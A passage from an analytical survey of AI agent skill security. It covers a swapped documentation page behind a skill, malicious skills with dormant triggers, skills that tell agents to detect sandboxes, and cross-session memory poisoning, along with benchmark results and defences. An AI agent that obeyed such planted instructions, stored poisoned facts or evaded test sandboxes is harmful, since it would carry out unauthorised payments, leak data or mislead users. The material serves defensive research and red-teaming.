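Three months later, Johannes Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the traces the experiment had left on GitHub. The skill was still online on September 23, and its SKILL.md contained no malicious lines. The file tells the agent to consult the Stitch documentation, treat it as authoritative, install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details. As Hoppe points out, an honest author would write much the same for new software that is still changing. The only thing wrong is the documentation address, which contains Stitch's name but does not belong to Google. It appears in a list of references at the end of the file, far from the steps that depend on it.

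Anyone can therefore inspect the package and the misleading link. The repository cannot show what the linked page contained in May or June, or how many agents followed the link. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed either claim. AIR also had a commercial interest, since it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. *Partnering with Air*, a post by Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors, describes the company's business as supply chain defence for AI.

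Install counts offer a rough check on AIR's figure of 26,000 agents. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 27,500 installs on July 7, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 30,624 on July 29, though the two sites may count differently. If installs had been rising at the same rate before July 7, the count would have been about 25,400 when AIR published its report. So 26,000 is believable as a number of installs. It is harder to believe as a number of agents that opened the replaced page and ran the script, because nearly every install would have had to lead to that. Yet The Hacker News reports that AIR counted agents by the email addresses it received. Installs by routes that skills.sh does not count may explain some of the difference.

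The method is better supported than the figures. The Hacker News agrees that the scanners AIR named check only the submitted package, and adds that real attackers had been submitting clean skills for months while keeping the payload on an outside site.

### Why a hash and a fresh scan find nothing

AIR replaced the page without changing its address in SKILL.md, so the skill's hash stayed the same. An update command would have found nothing to update, and pinning the skill would have preserved the link but not the page's content.

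A fresh scan has the same difficulty. Even daily scans like ClawHub's should give the same result if the files and rules haven't changed. Stricter rules might flag the link, but they would also have flagged it in May, when the page was harmless. Using a language model to check the skill for signs of bad intent probably would not help much either. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, an article by the security company CertiK, explains that ClawHub's model-based reviewer mainly checks whether a skill's stated purpose matches what it asks for. A request for the Stitch documentation closely matches the purpose of a skill that builds pages with Stitch.

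A scanner that followed the link in May would have found genuine documentation. To catch the change, it would have had to keep a copy, fetch the page again after the replacement and distinguish an attack from an ordinary revision. Documentation for new software changes often, and a download step alone is weak evidence of an attack, as with the Paperclip skills. Agents would also have read the new page between the replacement and the scanner's next visit.

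The linked site, however, did not belong to Google even on the first day. A scanner could have caught this by comparing the address with Google's own address for Stitch, without predicting any later change. Hoppe thinks a reader who doesn't know offhand where Google hosts the tool has no chance of noticing. That is probably right for someone in a hurry, but a scanner could look up the address, at least for well-known products. This check would fail if the link led to the product's real site and somebody later took over that site.

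On July 27, five weeks after AIR's disclosure, Tessl, a site that reviews skills, showed that brand-landingpage had passed all 16 of the site's validation checks, which cover structure and formatting rather than safety.

### Libraries downloaded when the skill runs

When a script names a library without a version, as minutes-helper does with its date library, it creates the same gap as a web page. SafeDep explains how this can happen with Python, a programming language common in skills. A script can list the libraries it needs in a comment at the top of the file. The program that runs the script reads this list, sets up a temporary environment, downloads the libraries and starts the script, all without showing the user. In older attacks through software libraries, the harmful code had to exist when the victim installed the package, but here it can be added later. SafeDep does not regard this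 as a flaw in Python's tools. The specification recommends exact versions but does not require them.

brand-landingpage had this weakness as well, because it asked the agent to make sure that the Stitch software was at its latest version. Even with the correct link, a bad release of that software could have reached users through an unchanged skill.

Libraries are easier to control than web pages, though, because the skill's author can pin them to a fixed version. The author also has to pin any libraries that those libraries download, because otherwise they can still change. Package registries also have people and programs examining new releases, as the Paperclip attacker found on PyPI. A documentation page usually has no version number that an agent can request, and probably nobody scans it for malware.

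### Keeping a copy, or approving the address

The most dependable remedy for a setup guide is to store a reviewed copy inside the skill. The hash then covers the guide, scanners can read it, and its author can change it only by publishing a new version of the skill. If the repository's maintainers had required this in May, agents would have kept reading the genuine Stitch instructions whatever AIR did to its own site.

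But a stored copy goes out of date. The skill's stated reason for using a link, that the Stitch software was new and still evolving, is a good one. An agent with an old copy may try commands that no longer work, so someone has to refresh the copy and review it each time. A stored copy is also useless for a skill that looks up today's exchange rates or searches the news.

Another option is to let an agent read any page but take instructions only from addresses that somebody has reviewed. This is hard to enforce because a model receives a web page as text, alongside the skill's instructions and the user's request, and can mistake one for another. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, a news report on an earlier wave of attacks, warns that scanning cannot catch targeted attacks that exploit this confusion, known as prompt injections. The software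 around the model therefore has to apply the rule, for instance by refusing to open unreviewed addresses during setup or by asking the user before it runs anything downloaded from one.

Approving an address means trusting its owner with every future version of the page. A reviewer who read AIR's page in May and put its address on the list would have let the later page through too. The reviewer needs to ask who owns the site, and can learn little about that from the page's current text.

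Public registries could hardly do this by hand. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports more than a million skills on skills.sh, with authors publishing several hundred new ones a day by early February 2026, and concludes that manual review cannot keep up. A company whose staff use forty skills could do it much more easily. The Hacker News recommends that companies first find out which skills their agents already have, then bring in new ones through a single source they control and check what each skill links to.

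### Limiting what a skill can reach

All of this depends on somebody recognising a bad address, but limits on access can help even when nobody does. Olejnik writes in a blog post about malicious skills that "permissions define the blast radius, not the intent." The brand-landingpage skill only needs to reach Stitch, write to one project folder and use one access key. Under those limits, a script from the replaced page could not have read login keys elsewhere on the disk or sent anything to a server outside the list of permitted sites. If the user, rather than the skill's author, had written that list, the agent's first attempt to open AIR's page would have failed and revealed the odd address while the page was still harmless.

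Agents commonly give skills much more access than this. For example, an OpenClaw skill inherits the agent's access to stored credentials and its ability to send messages, according to Snyk. The allowed-tools field only removes permission prompts, so it does not limit this access.

CertiK argued in March 2026 that agent platforms should make containment their main defence, because some harmful skills will get through review. Fixed rules look for recognisable patterns in code, so an attacker can evade them by writing the same behaviour differently. Review by a language model is better at noticing suspicious intent, but it can miss something dangerous inside a workflow that looks normal. CertiK compares its proposal to the approach of Apple, which reviews the apps in its store but also confines each app on the phone. It wants agents to run third-party skills in a sandbox unless the user decides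 otherwise, and to limit each skill to the permissions it has declared in advance.

The argument fits the AIR case well, because containment doesn't depend on when the payload arrives. CertiK also deserves credit for making it while promoting its own skill scanner. But the comparison with phones is imperfect. A phone app is a separate program, so the operating system can tell which app has asked for the camera. A skill's instructions join everything else in the model's context, so when the agent issues a command, the software around it may be unable to tell whether the skill, the user or a web page prompted it. The software could instead narrow the whole agent's permissions from when it loads a skill until the task is finished, though this would be clumsy for a task that needs three skills at once.

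Isolation also doesn't protect what is inside the sandbox. If a sandboxed agent had followed AIR's replaced page, the script would still have run, with access to whatever the user had put there, including the Stitch key. SafeDep therefore recommends also restricting the agent's network access to the resources it needs. The sandbox itself can have flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2026-28457* (2026) records one, since fixed, that let a specially made skill write files outside OpenClaw's sandbox folder.

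### The cost of isolation in everyday use

Anthropic's offline container for skills would have stopped the AIR attack. It would also have stopped brand-landingpage from working with a harmless link, because the skill has to install software and contact Google. Many useful skills also need outside services or data. A skill that books travel needs live prices, a calendar and a way to pay, and one that sorts email needs access to the user's messages.

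The Decoder calls tightly controlled environments the only real countermeasure to malicious skills, but also the opposite of what OpenClaw is designed to do. People install OpenClaw so that it can act on their own machine with their own accounts. CertiK acknowledges that people switch off a sandbox if it is hard to use, repeatedly asks for confirmation or breaks too many common skills, which leaves the platform relying on scans and warnings again. At the time of CertiK's article, OpenClaw's sandbox was optional, and with it off, the agent's tools ran directly on the user's machine. Until that changes, CertiK advises keeping OpenClaw away from sensitive files, credentials and anything else of high value.

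Strict isolation by default is still a sensible choice for skills that only transform files the user gives them, such as minutes-helper without its holiday page, because they lose almost nothing by it. For skills that need the web, the user can split the work between a session that browses without credentials and a second that holds the credentials but cannot browse. This takes more effort, and the user has to read any notes passed from the first session to the second, because the notes could contain malicious instructions.

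## A survey of 98,380 skills: triggers that never fired in the sandbox

AIR kept its payload outside the package, but a skill with an unfired trigger already contains its payload, so a reviewer can find it by reading the files or, with luck, by running them. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both on a large scale and confirmed 157 malicious skills on good evidence. They also sampled the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and judged that 93.2 per cent of the sample contained dormant triggers. If that is right, two registries held thousands of sleeper skills in January 2026, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

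### How 98,380 skills became 157

The survey covered 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, two community registries that, like skills.sh, index public GitHub repositories. The researchers first ran a static check for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads login keys or downloads and runs a program. They searched the scripts with fixed rules and used the language model GPT-5.2 to check each SKILL.md for hidden instructions and wording that overrides the user or pushes the agent towards unsafe actions.

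This check flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers ran them in containers with fake login keys and other fake credentials as bait, and recorded network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system. They ran each skill three to five times, with different requests and a 60-second time limit. The fake credentials open nothing, so if one turns up in traffic to an unfamiliar server, the skill has probably stolen it.

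In these runs, 762 skills showed at least one warning sign: a fake credential leaving the container, a connection to an undocumented address, hidden code unpacking itself, or an unexpected use of administrator rights. Two of the authors separately reviewed all 762, comparing each skill's documentation with its code and behaviour. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious.

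| Stage | Skills remaining | Skills set aside | The researchers' view of those set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | None | None |
| Flagged by the static check | 4,287 | 94,093 | Likely benign |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 3,525 | Unconfirmed |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 605 | Unconfirmed, most of them benign tools |

The registries' maintainers made their own assessments and removed 147 of the 157 malicious skills within 30 days, and eventually all of them, which is the best outside support for the finding. The paper's headline precision (the share of flagged skills that are in fact malicious) of 99.6 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the method had already sorted the skills it was tested on. The test set's 150 malicious skills came from the 157, and its 150 benign ones came from those the static check had passed.

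One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each imitating a different brand, so there were fewer attackers than skills.

### Skills that wait for the right machine

A skill of this kind does only its advertised job until its trigger condition is met. One of the confirmed skills, Stealth Ops, downloaded a second program only if it had administrator rights, the machine's name marked it as a production system (one that does a company's live work), and the time was outside office hours. A test container is unlikely to have a production name, so something else in the skill probably led to its detection. Two other skills did nothing harmful until they received a particular codeword through Claude Code's hooks, which run programs at set points in the agent's work.

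Liu and colleagues catalogued the confirmed skills' undocumented features, meaning anything a user could not have inferred from the public description. Conditional triggers made up 18.4 per cent of these features, compared with 47.2 per cent for network addresses.

The survey was poorly suited to setting off such triggers, partly because of its short time limit and partly because of how its test requests were written. GPT-5.2 wrote three requests for each skill, covering a typical use, an unusual one and a hostile one, based on the skill's name, description and declared entry points. If a payload waits for a request that the description doesn't hint at, these requests would set it off only by accident.

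### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a trigger fires with probability p each time a skill is run. The probability that it never fires in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one run exposes the payload is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. No skill in the survey was run more than five times. If p = 0.1, five runs have a 41 per cent chance of exposing the payload (1 − 0.9⁵).

| Chance of firing in one run | Exposed by 3 runs | Exposed by 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
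|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 97% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 41% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5% | 299 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

A clean result is therefore weak evidence against a rare trigger. If a reviewer believes that one flagged skill in ten has a trigger with a probability p = 0.1 of firing in each run, five clean runs of one skill should lower the estimated chance that it has such a trigger only from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

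The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. For example, if a payload acts only between two and four in the morning, five runs at random times of day would expose it 35 per cent of the time, but five runs in a row at noon would never expose it. The same problem affects a trigger that checks the machine's name, because the name doesn't change between runs in the same container. A tester who can do only five runs should vary the conditions as much as possible between them.

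If a skill is set to trigger on a fixed date, p is zero before that date, however many runs the tester makes. On that date, p may jump to one on every machine that has the skill. The tester can trigger the skill early by setting the container's clock forward, provided that the skill reads the local clock and the tester picks a suitable date. This would not have worked on AIR's skill, because AIR changed the page on its own server, at a time that did not depend on anyone else's clock.

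Watching for longer takes a lot of server time. The researchers' server had 256 GB of memory, enough for at most 128 of their 2 GB containers at once. The whole survey took about 72 hours. Watching all 4,287 candidates for one day each would have kept the same server busy for more than a month, and would still have missed any payload with a two-day delay.

### The claim of mass dormancy

Liu and colleagues' test left 4,130 of the 4,287 flagged skills unconfirmed. To check whether it had missed anything, two researchers read a random tenth of these, 413 skills, and judged that 93.2 per cent had triggers the test had not activated, such as a 24-hour delay or a check for a production machine. They judged 4.9 per cent to be legitimate security tools and 1.9 per cent to be attacks that the test had missed because they needed more than one session.

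Applied to all 4,130 skills, the 93.2 per cent comes to about 3,850, almost 25 times the number confirmed and about one in every 26 on the two registries. An appendix to the paper calls this group "dormant malware".

Another appendix, on the limits of the sandbox, describes the 4,130 as including "an unknown number" of dormant threats. If the sample of 413 skills were a sound measurement, that number would be known to within about a hundred, the margin left by random sampling error.

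The 93.2 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the 605 skills that showed a warning sign but failed the manual review. They describe most of these as benign, such as tools for testing security or managing passwords, and only a smaller group as dormant or incomplete. The paper cites an appendix for the exact breakdown, but that appendix describes only the test environment.

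These 605 skills are part of the 4,130. If "most" of them are benign, at least 303 are, and a random tenth of the 4,130 should have included about 30 of those. The reviewers found only about 20 benign skills in the entire sample. Chance would produce a shortfall that large only about once in 40 samples. Even then, all 3,525 skills that showed no warning sign would have to be malicious, because the 303 alone should have put more benign skills in the sample than the reviewers found.

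The claim would also undermine the reason for having a sandbox. Liu and colleagues ran the skills because they believed a static check cannot separate malice from ordinary functions, since reading a stored key, for example, may be theft or normal configuration. But if the sample is right, about 4,080 of the 4,287 flagged skills were malicious, so the static check alone had a precision of 95 per cent. The sandbox would have confirmed only 4 per cent of the malicious skills it was given.

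The patterns look too broad for that. In the simplified form the researchers publish, one matches "always" or "must" followed by a word such as "run", which would flag a skill that tells the agent to always run the tests before saving its work. Another matches any comment hidden in a page's formatting. The full rules handle more special cases, but it would be surprising if they made almost no mistakes. The paper itself criticises a competing scanner for treating harmless code and documentation as attacks.

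*Context Matters* (2026) compares flagged skills with the repositories around them, based on whether the skill's function fits the rest of the project and whether the project has a history. A password manager's skill that reads passwords would look much less suspicious in the password manager's own repository. Doing this for the 413 sampled skills would have helped separate malicious conditional code from harmless conditional code.

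### What the sample can support

The 93.2 per cent shows at most that two people who read the files found conditions in most of the sampled skills that the test had not met, and thought something suspicious lay behind them. The two agreed closely, but they shared the same definition and could both be wrong. Nobody watched the suspected payloads run. Liu and colleagues elsewhere reserve the word "malicious" for abuse they have confirmed by behaviour, and none of these skills meets that standard. The registries' removals don't confirm the suspicions either, because the researchers reported only the 157.

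The conclusion that 157 is a minimum is still reasonable, but it is better supported by the 1.9 per cent of reviewed skills, about eight, in which the reviewers identified a specific attack that the test had missed. Applied to all 4,130, that rate gives about 78 more malicious skills, with a range of roughly 35 to 155 from sampling error alone. That would raise the total by about half, or double it at the upper end, which is a serious undercount but not one of thousands.

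This estimate leaves out the 94,093 skills that passed the static check. The researchers examined some of these for their benign test set and had to replace 12 because the two reviewers disagreed about them. The disagreement shows how uncertain it can be to judge a skill by reading it, even when no rule has flagged it, though it doesn't mean the 12 skills were malicious.

Later work has mostly used the smaller number. *Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026) cites 157 confirmed skills and distinguishes an author's intent to cause harm from the harm that a skill's permissions would allow. Many of the sampled skills may belong in the second category, because a conditional download can be dangerous even if its author means well.

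Other evidence suggests that attackers have mostly not delayed their attacks. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that 607 of them, or 86.3 per cent, told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting work. Most of these came from a few large campaigns. In the survey, 118 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills included a step that downloads and runs an outside program. Both collections are biased, because a skill that attacks at once is easier to catch than one that waits. They can't show that dormant skills are rare, but they do show that an attacker could get into a registry in early 2026 without making a skill dormant.

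### Solving for the trigger

Researchers had the same problem with ordinary malware long before agent skills existed. In 2008, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, described MineSweeper, a program that works out the trigger condition instead of waiting for it. They called random testing "hopelessly inefficient". In their example, a worm attacks only when the clock reads 10:06 on November 9, so a tester who tried random minutes of the year would have a one in 525,600 chance of triggering it each time.

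MineSweeper treats the clock reading as an unknown, like x in an equation. It runs the program until it reaches a branch that depends on the unknown, then records the condition for taking each path. Here the branches require the day to be 9, the hour 10, the month 11 and the minute 6. A separate program, called a solver, looks for a value that satisfies all the conditions along a path. MineSweeper then reruns the malware in a controlled environment with that value as the time, so the analyst can watch the result.

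Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four real programs, and each took between 2 and 28 minutes to analyze. In one version of the NetSky email worm, MineSweeper found the attack window, from six to nine in the morning on February 26, 2004, in about nine minutes. In the MyDoom worm, it found two attack dates and the date the worm would stop spreading.

MineSweeper suggests which inputs to treat as unknown, but the analyst has to choose them, and the solver can run out of time or memory on a complicated condition. No program can find every trigger in every piece of software, because that would require solving a problem that has been proved unsolvable in general.

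MineSweeper started from programs that analysts already suspected. An app store instead has thousands of mostly harmless programs and perhaps one with a hidden trigger. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) looks for the check that sets off the hidden behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself. It reads an Android app's code without running it and searches for sensitive operations guarded by a condition that only very narrow circumstances can meet, such as one hard-coded date or a small area on the map.

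Their results show that innocent triggers are common. The program finished analysing 4,950 apps that used the time, and 1,026 of them had code that depended on a time check. The check was suspiciously narrow in 302 apps and guarded a sensitive operation in 30, and 10 apps remained after a final filter. Across checks on time, location and text messages, the program flagged 35 of 9,327 apps from Google's Play Store.

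Fratantonio and colleagues inspected all 35 by hand. Every one had a real trigger, but most were legitimate. Some apps stopped working after an expiry date, some counted down to an event, and one welcomed users when they arrived at a Japanese railway station. Only two had something like a backdoor. One of these, MyRemotePhone, would send the phone's location to anyone who texted it the right words.

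Even after four rounds of filtering, only 2 of the 35 triggers, about 6 per cent, looked malicious. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Google had already screened its apps and Liu and colleagues had selected skills that resembled attacks. Still, a result as high as 93 per cent needs more support than a reading of the files.

Detectors developed after TriggerScope look more closely at the code a trigger guards and whether it belongs in the app. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) points out that TriggerScope checks only whether that code calls a sensitive function, and that judging the code properly is difficult because malware has no formal definition. *Difuzer* (2021) uses machine learning to find triggers that differ from normal ones. In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*,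 Alecci, Bissyandé and colleagues use the fact that a planted trigger and its payload usually have little to do with the rest of the app.

Researchers could not compare these tools fairly at first, because nobody had a collection of apps whose hidden triggers were known. *TriggerZoo* (2022) created one by planting triggers in Android apps. Planting triggers in ordinary skills would let researchers measure directly how many dormant payloads a 60-second test misses, and how often a human reader mistakes an innocent condition for a malicious one.

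### Applying this to skills

The old methods should work well on a skill's scripts, because most are plain text, whereas MineSweeper had to analyze compressed programs without their source code. The 413 sampled skills would be a good place to start, since the reviewers had already identified the kinds of condition involved. Someone could set the clock forward a day, give the container a production name and run the same skills again. That would take far less computing time than watching them for weeks, and it would show which conditions set off an attack. Liu and colleagues recommend longer monitoring under varied conditions, but only as a future improvement.

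Instructions in plain language are harder for a solver to handle. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to behave differently when a user mentions an acquisition, a solver has no number to find, and what counts as a mention depends on how the model interprets the request. This matters because 84.2 per cent of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues labelled in the confirmed skills were in SKILL.md files, and only 8.5 per cent were in scripts. But conditions written in English are easy to read, so a language model could list every condition in the skill's text and write a test request to meet each one. Those requests would cover much more than requests based on the skill's description.

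A skill can also interfere with its own test, which the older malware could not do in the same way. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) reports that a malicious skill can instruct the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox, or persuade it to stop before the harmful step. The paper recommends more realistic and varied sandboxes, imitation outside services, repeated runs with differently worded requests, and agents that carry out a skill's steps even when its text discourages them. It also acknowledges that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill might do. When a run looks clean, a tester should therefore check what the agent did, since it may have stopped early and tested only part of the skill.

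## Instructions stored in one session and triggered in a later one

In some attacks, the agent saves something harmful in one session and acts on it in a later one, by which time the skill or web page it came from may be gone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a Sleeper Attack in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* and measure how often it works on seven language models. A test that uses a fresh container for every run cannot expose such an attack. Liu and colleagues thought 1.9 per cent of their sampled skills contained an attack that needed two sessions.

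### The wrong meeting room

Suppose someone has taken over the public-holiday page that minutes-helper links to and added a line saying that the usual meeting room is Room 4, when the team actually meets in Room 2. When a user asks for minutes, the agent opens the page, writes correct minutes and saves a note that the usual room is Room 4. Ten days later, in a new session that doesn't involve minutes-helper, the user asks the agent to invite everyone to the usual room. The agent looks up its note and sends the team to Room 4.

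A reviewer with only the first session's record would see an ordinary request, a page of holidays, correct minutes and one saved note. The note is a clue, since meeting rooms are out of place on a holiday page, but agents often save small facts like this and nothing has gone wrong yet. A reviewer with only the second record would see the agent look up the usual room and use it, as the user asked, with no outside page in the session. To find the fault, someone has to trace the note back to the page or already know that the team meets in Room 2.

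Automatic detectors also do badly on single sessions. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source detectors of malicious instructions on cross-session attacks. The best one flagged 14.8 per cent of cases in the session that stored the content and 36.2 per cent in the session that used it.

### What the attacker stores, and where

Li and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker plants and where the agent keeps it. In latent instruction planting, the attacker plants an instruction for the agent to carry out later. In proactive information elicitation, the instruction has the agent first ask the user for a detail the attacker lacks, such as an account number. In persistent information corruption, the attacker changes a saved fact and waits for the agent to rely on it, as in the meeting room example.

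The agent can keep this content in its session context (the conversation so far), in memory (notes it saves and looks up later), or in skills. In this benchmark the agent can edit its own skills, so the attacker doesn't have to publish one. A web page or another tool's output can lead the agent to add a harmful line to a skill it already has.

In the paper's notation, hₜ is the record of the agent's work on request t, and U is 1 if that work achieves the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. In a Sleeper Attack, U(hₜ) = 0 for the request during which the agent stores the content, and U(hₜ₊ₖ) = 1 for some later request. The later request can be innocent, as long as it leads the agent to use what it stored.

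### Seven models and 1,896 tests

Li and colleagues used language models to generate 474 cases and ran each in four versions: an immediate attack without storage, and one attack for each of the three kinds of storage. The harms included unauthorised payments, account takeovers, unsafe commands to home devices and leaks of private data. A language model simulated the replies from the agent's 330 tools so that no test could move real money. The researchers then used fixed rules to check whether the agent had taken the harmful actions in the right order and with the attacker's values.

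The table shows the average success rate across the seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Immediate attack | Session context | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction with missing details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| An altered fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Altered facts worked best, probably because the agent only has to carry out the user's own request with a wrong value. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent used a product number the attacker had supplied.

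A model's resistance to immediate attacks poorly predicted its resistance to other attacks. Gemini-3.1-Pro carried out 6.2 per cent of the immediate instructions but 92.6 per cent of those stored in a skill. GPT-5.4 carried out none of the instructions in its session context but about 35 per cent of those in memory or a skill. Qwen3.5-Flash had the lowest overall attack success rate, 11.2 per cent, but attacks using altered facts in its session context succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

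The user may notice little because the agent often also does the requested work. In one run, a user asked for coffee shops. The agent asked for a private code repository's ID and a collaborator's name, gave that collaborator access, and then listed the coffee shops.

All these figures come from two requests within one session. To test the attack across sessions, Li and colleagues took the cases in which two Qwen models had saved the content but the attack had not succeeded, and sent another harmless request in a new session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, many instructions saved in memory that had failed in the original session worked in the new one, raising the total success rate from 41.0 to 85.6 per cent. For instructions saved in skills, the rate rose only from 27.2 to 28.6 per cent.

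Waiting longer gave limited protection. In a test of altered facts over up to 20 interactions, the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 62.7 to 40.7 per cent for session context, but only from 68.5 to 63.1 per cent for skills.

The trigger also made a large difference. Instructions in session context that were set to trigger on a particular tool worked 12 per cent of the time on both Qwen models, while those set to trigger on a mention of time, such as a deadline, worked more than 80 per cent. Testers should therefore include ordinary details like deadlines and places in their requests.

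### Three defences and a test with working tools

Li and colleagues tried three defences on four of the models, with 450 cases each. Without a defence, 31.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding cautionary rules to the agent's instructions reduced this to 21.4 per cent, and having a second model flag unsafe tool results reduced it to 19.8 per cent. The best defence also checked each proposed change to memory or a skill and blocked those it judged unsafe, but 16.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

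Altered facts are especially hard to catch with content screening, because a statement such as "The usual room is Room 4" contains nothing suspicious. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested content screening on 360 false memories, and the screen refused none of them.

Li and colleagues also ran 150 tasks per model in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. About 40 per cent of the attacks succeeded on both Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Simulated tools therefore do not fully explain the results, though the tasks were artificial and the simulated user cooperated when the agent asked for missing details.

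### How far the benchmark applies to real use

The 39 per cent success rate is not a user's chance of harm, because in every case the researchers put the attacker's text in front of the agent and then chose a later request to match it. The agent's standing instructions also helped the attack by requiring the agent to review all its memory at the start of each request and to call tools without asking the user about details. An agent that searches its notes only when it needs them would come across planted content less often.

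The comparison with immediate attacks isn't quite fair either. Li and colleagues refined the attack wording for each kind of storage over up to three rounds, but adapted the immediate version from an older benchmark, so some of the difference may come from better wording. The scoring has errors too. Two people checked the success rules for 100 cases and agreed on 97, but each judged about ten of the rules wrong.

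Other features of the benchmark could make it understate the danger. It used the same attack wording for every model, whereas a real attacker could adapt the wording to the target. A sleeper skill also has an advantage over the web pages and tool results in these tests, because the user installed it for the agent to follow.

Xie and colleagues provide the best independent support for the general finding, because they ended the first session and discarded its conversation in every test. Across 486 cases and five models, 41.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Attacks that altered facts again succeeded most often, at 73.6 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for attacks on the agent's actions and 6.8 per cent for attempts to change its preferences.

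An attack succeeds only if the agent stores the content, the content reaches the model later, and it then changes the model's behaviour. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at these three stages. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0 per cent of attacks, but 93.3 per cent of those reached the model later and all of these changed its behaviour, for an overall rate of about 35 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3 per cent, but acted on only 39.6 per cent of those that reached it later, for an overall rate of 28 per cent. A check on saving would help most with a model like Llama, which stores almost anything. Content saved in files that the agent loaded automatically reached the model every time, while content it had to search for did so about half the time.

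Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant advertising in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends the assistant a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though this count doesn't measure how many of them changed an assistant's memory.

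### Why the instruction can outlive the skill

Deleting minutes-helper would leave its notes in place, because an ordinary text file does not record which skill added each line, so an uninstaller could not identify which lines to remove.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) documents a ClawHub skill called devinism that stores instructions for later sessions. Its publisher presents it as "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. The installer copies the skill into the local skills folder and adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. These files hold the agent's personality and rules, and OpenClaw loads them every time it runs. VirusTotal warns that deleting the skill's folder may leave the added lines behind. It doesn't report this happening to any user, but the installer was designed to make the content persist.

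Ordinary software can also plant such instructions. Cisco showed that an npm package's installation script could alter MEMORY.md, a notes file for Claude Code. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the file's first 200 lines into the system prompt, the basic instructions that shape the model's answers. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Claude Code 2.1.50 removed user memories from that prompt. The fix gives the notes less authority, but somebody still has to clean any file that an attacker has already changed.

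### Recording where each memory came from

If the note about Room 4 were labelled as coming from a web page, the agent could ask the user before relying on it. But the label has to stay with the information when the agent rewrites it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) warns that when an agent summarises an untrusted page in its own words, the summary can end up with no record of the page it came from.

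*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes that anything an agent produces should inherit the source labels of everything that went into it. A summary of a web page and two emails would have all three labels. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that adds a digital signature to each memory and records which earlier memories influenced it. The system stopped every attack in three sets of tests, but the tests ran in a deterministic harness built to isolate the mechanism, so its performance in daily use is unknown.

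The software also has to use the labels sensibly. *Utility Under Attack* tried ranking untrusted memories lower and found no workable setting. The penalty was 0.245 on a scale where relevance could add at most 0.45, so an untrusted memory could not outrank a moderately relevant trusted one. It is better to let the agent read untrusted memories but check their origin before it does anything risky, as *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes. But under Maloyan and Namiot's rule, everything the model has seen in a session counts as a cause of its next action, so one untrusted page could lead to tiresome approval requests for the rest of the session.

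### Approving lasting changes

An agent could also ask its owner before it saves a memory, edits a skill or schedules a task. Maloyan and Namiot describe how this can fail. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check that includes the attacker's web address, and the agent saves a summary. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The owner would approve the task because they want it, but they don't know that the address in it belongs to the attacker.

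The approval request therefore has to show the exact change and the source of each part. Maloyan and Namiot also propose tying each approval to a hash of the action and allowing its use only once, so that the agent could not reuse it for a different address. Their paper describes a design, and they have not yet measured its effect on attacks. Approval will probably work better for skills and standing instructions, which rarely change, than for everyday notes.

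### Keeping installed skills read-only

Planted instructions worked best in skills, partly because the benchmark let the agent edit skill files. If the agent can only read those files and a separate installer makes all changes, an attacker can't use the agent to plant instructions in them. The restriction has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can run commands with its user's full permissions may be able to remove it.

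Maloyan and Namiot examined OpenClaw's code as of April 27, 2026. By default, sandboxed sessions have no access to the workspace that holds the owner's skills. If the owner grants write access to it, a sandboxed group-chat session can put a skill where the owner's main session will load it. The researchers confirmed this path in the code but did not test how readily a model would write a harmful skill there.

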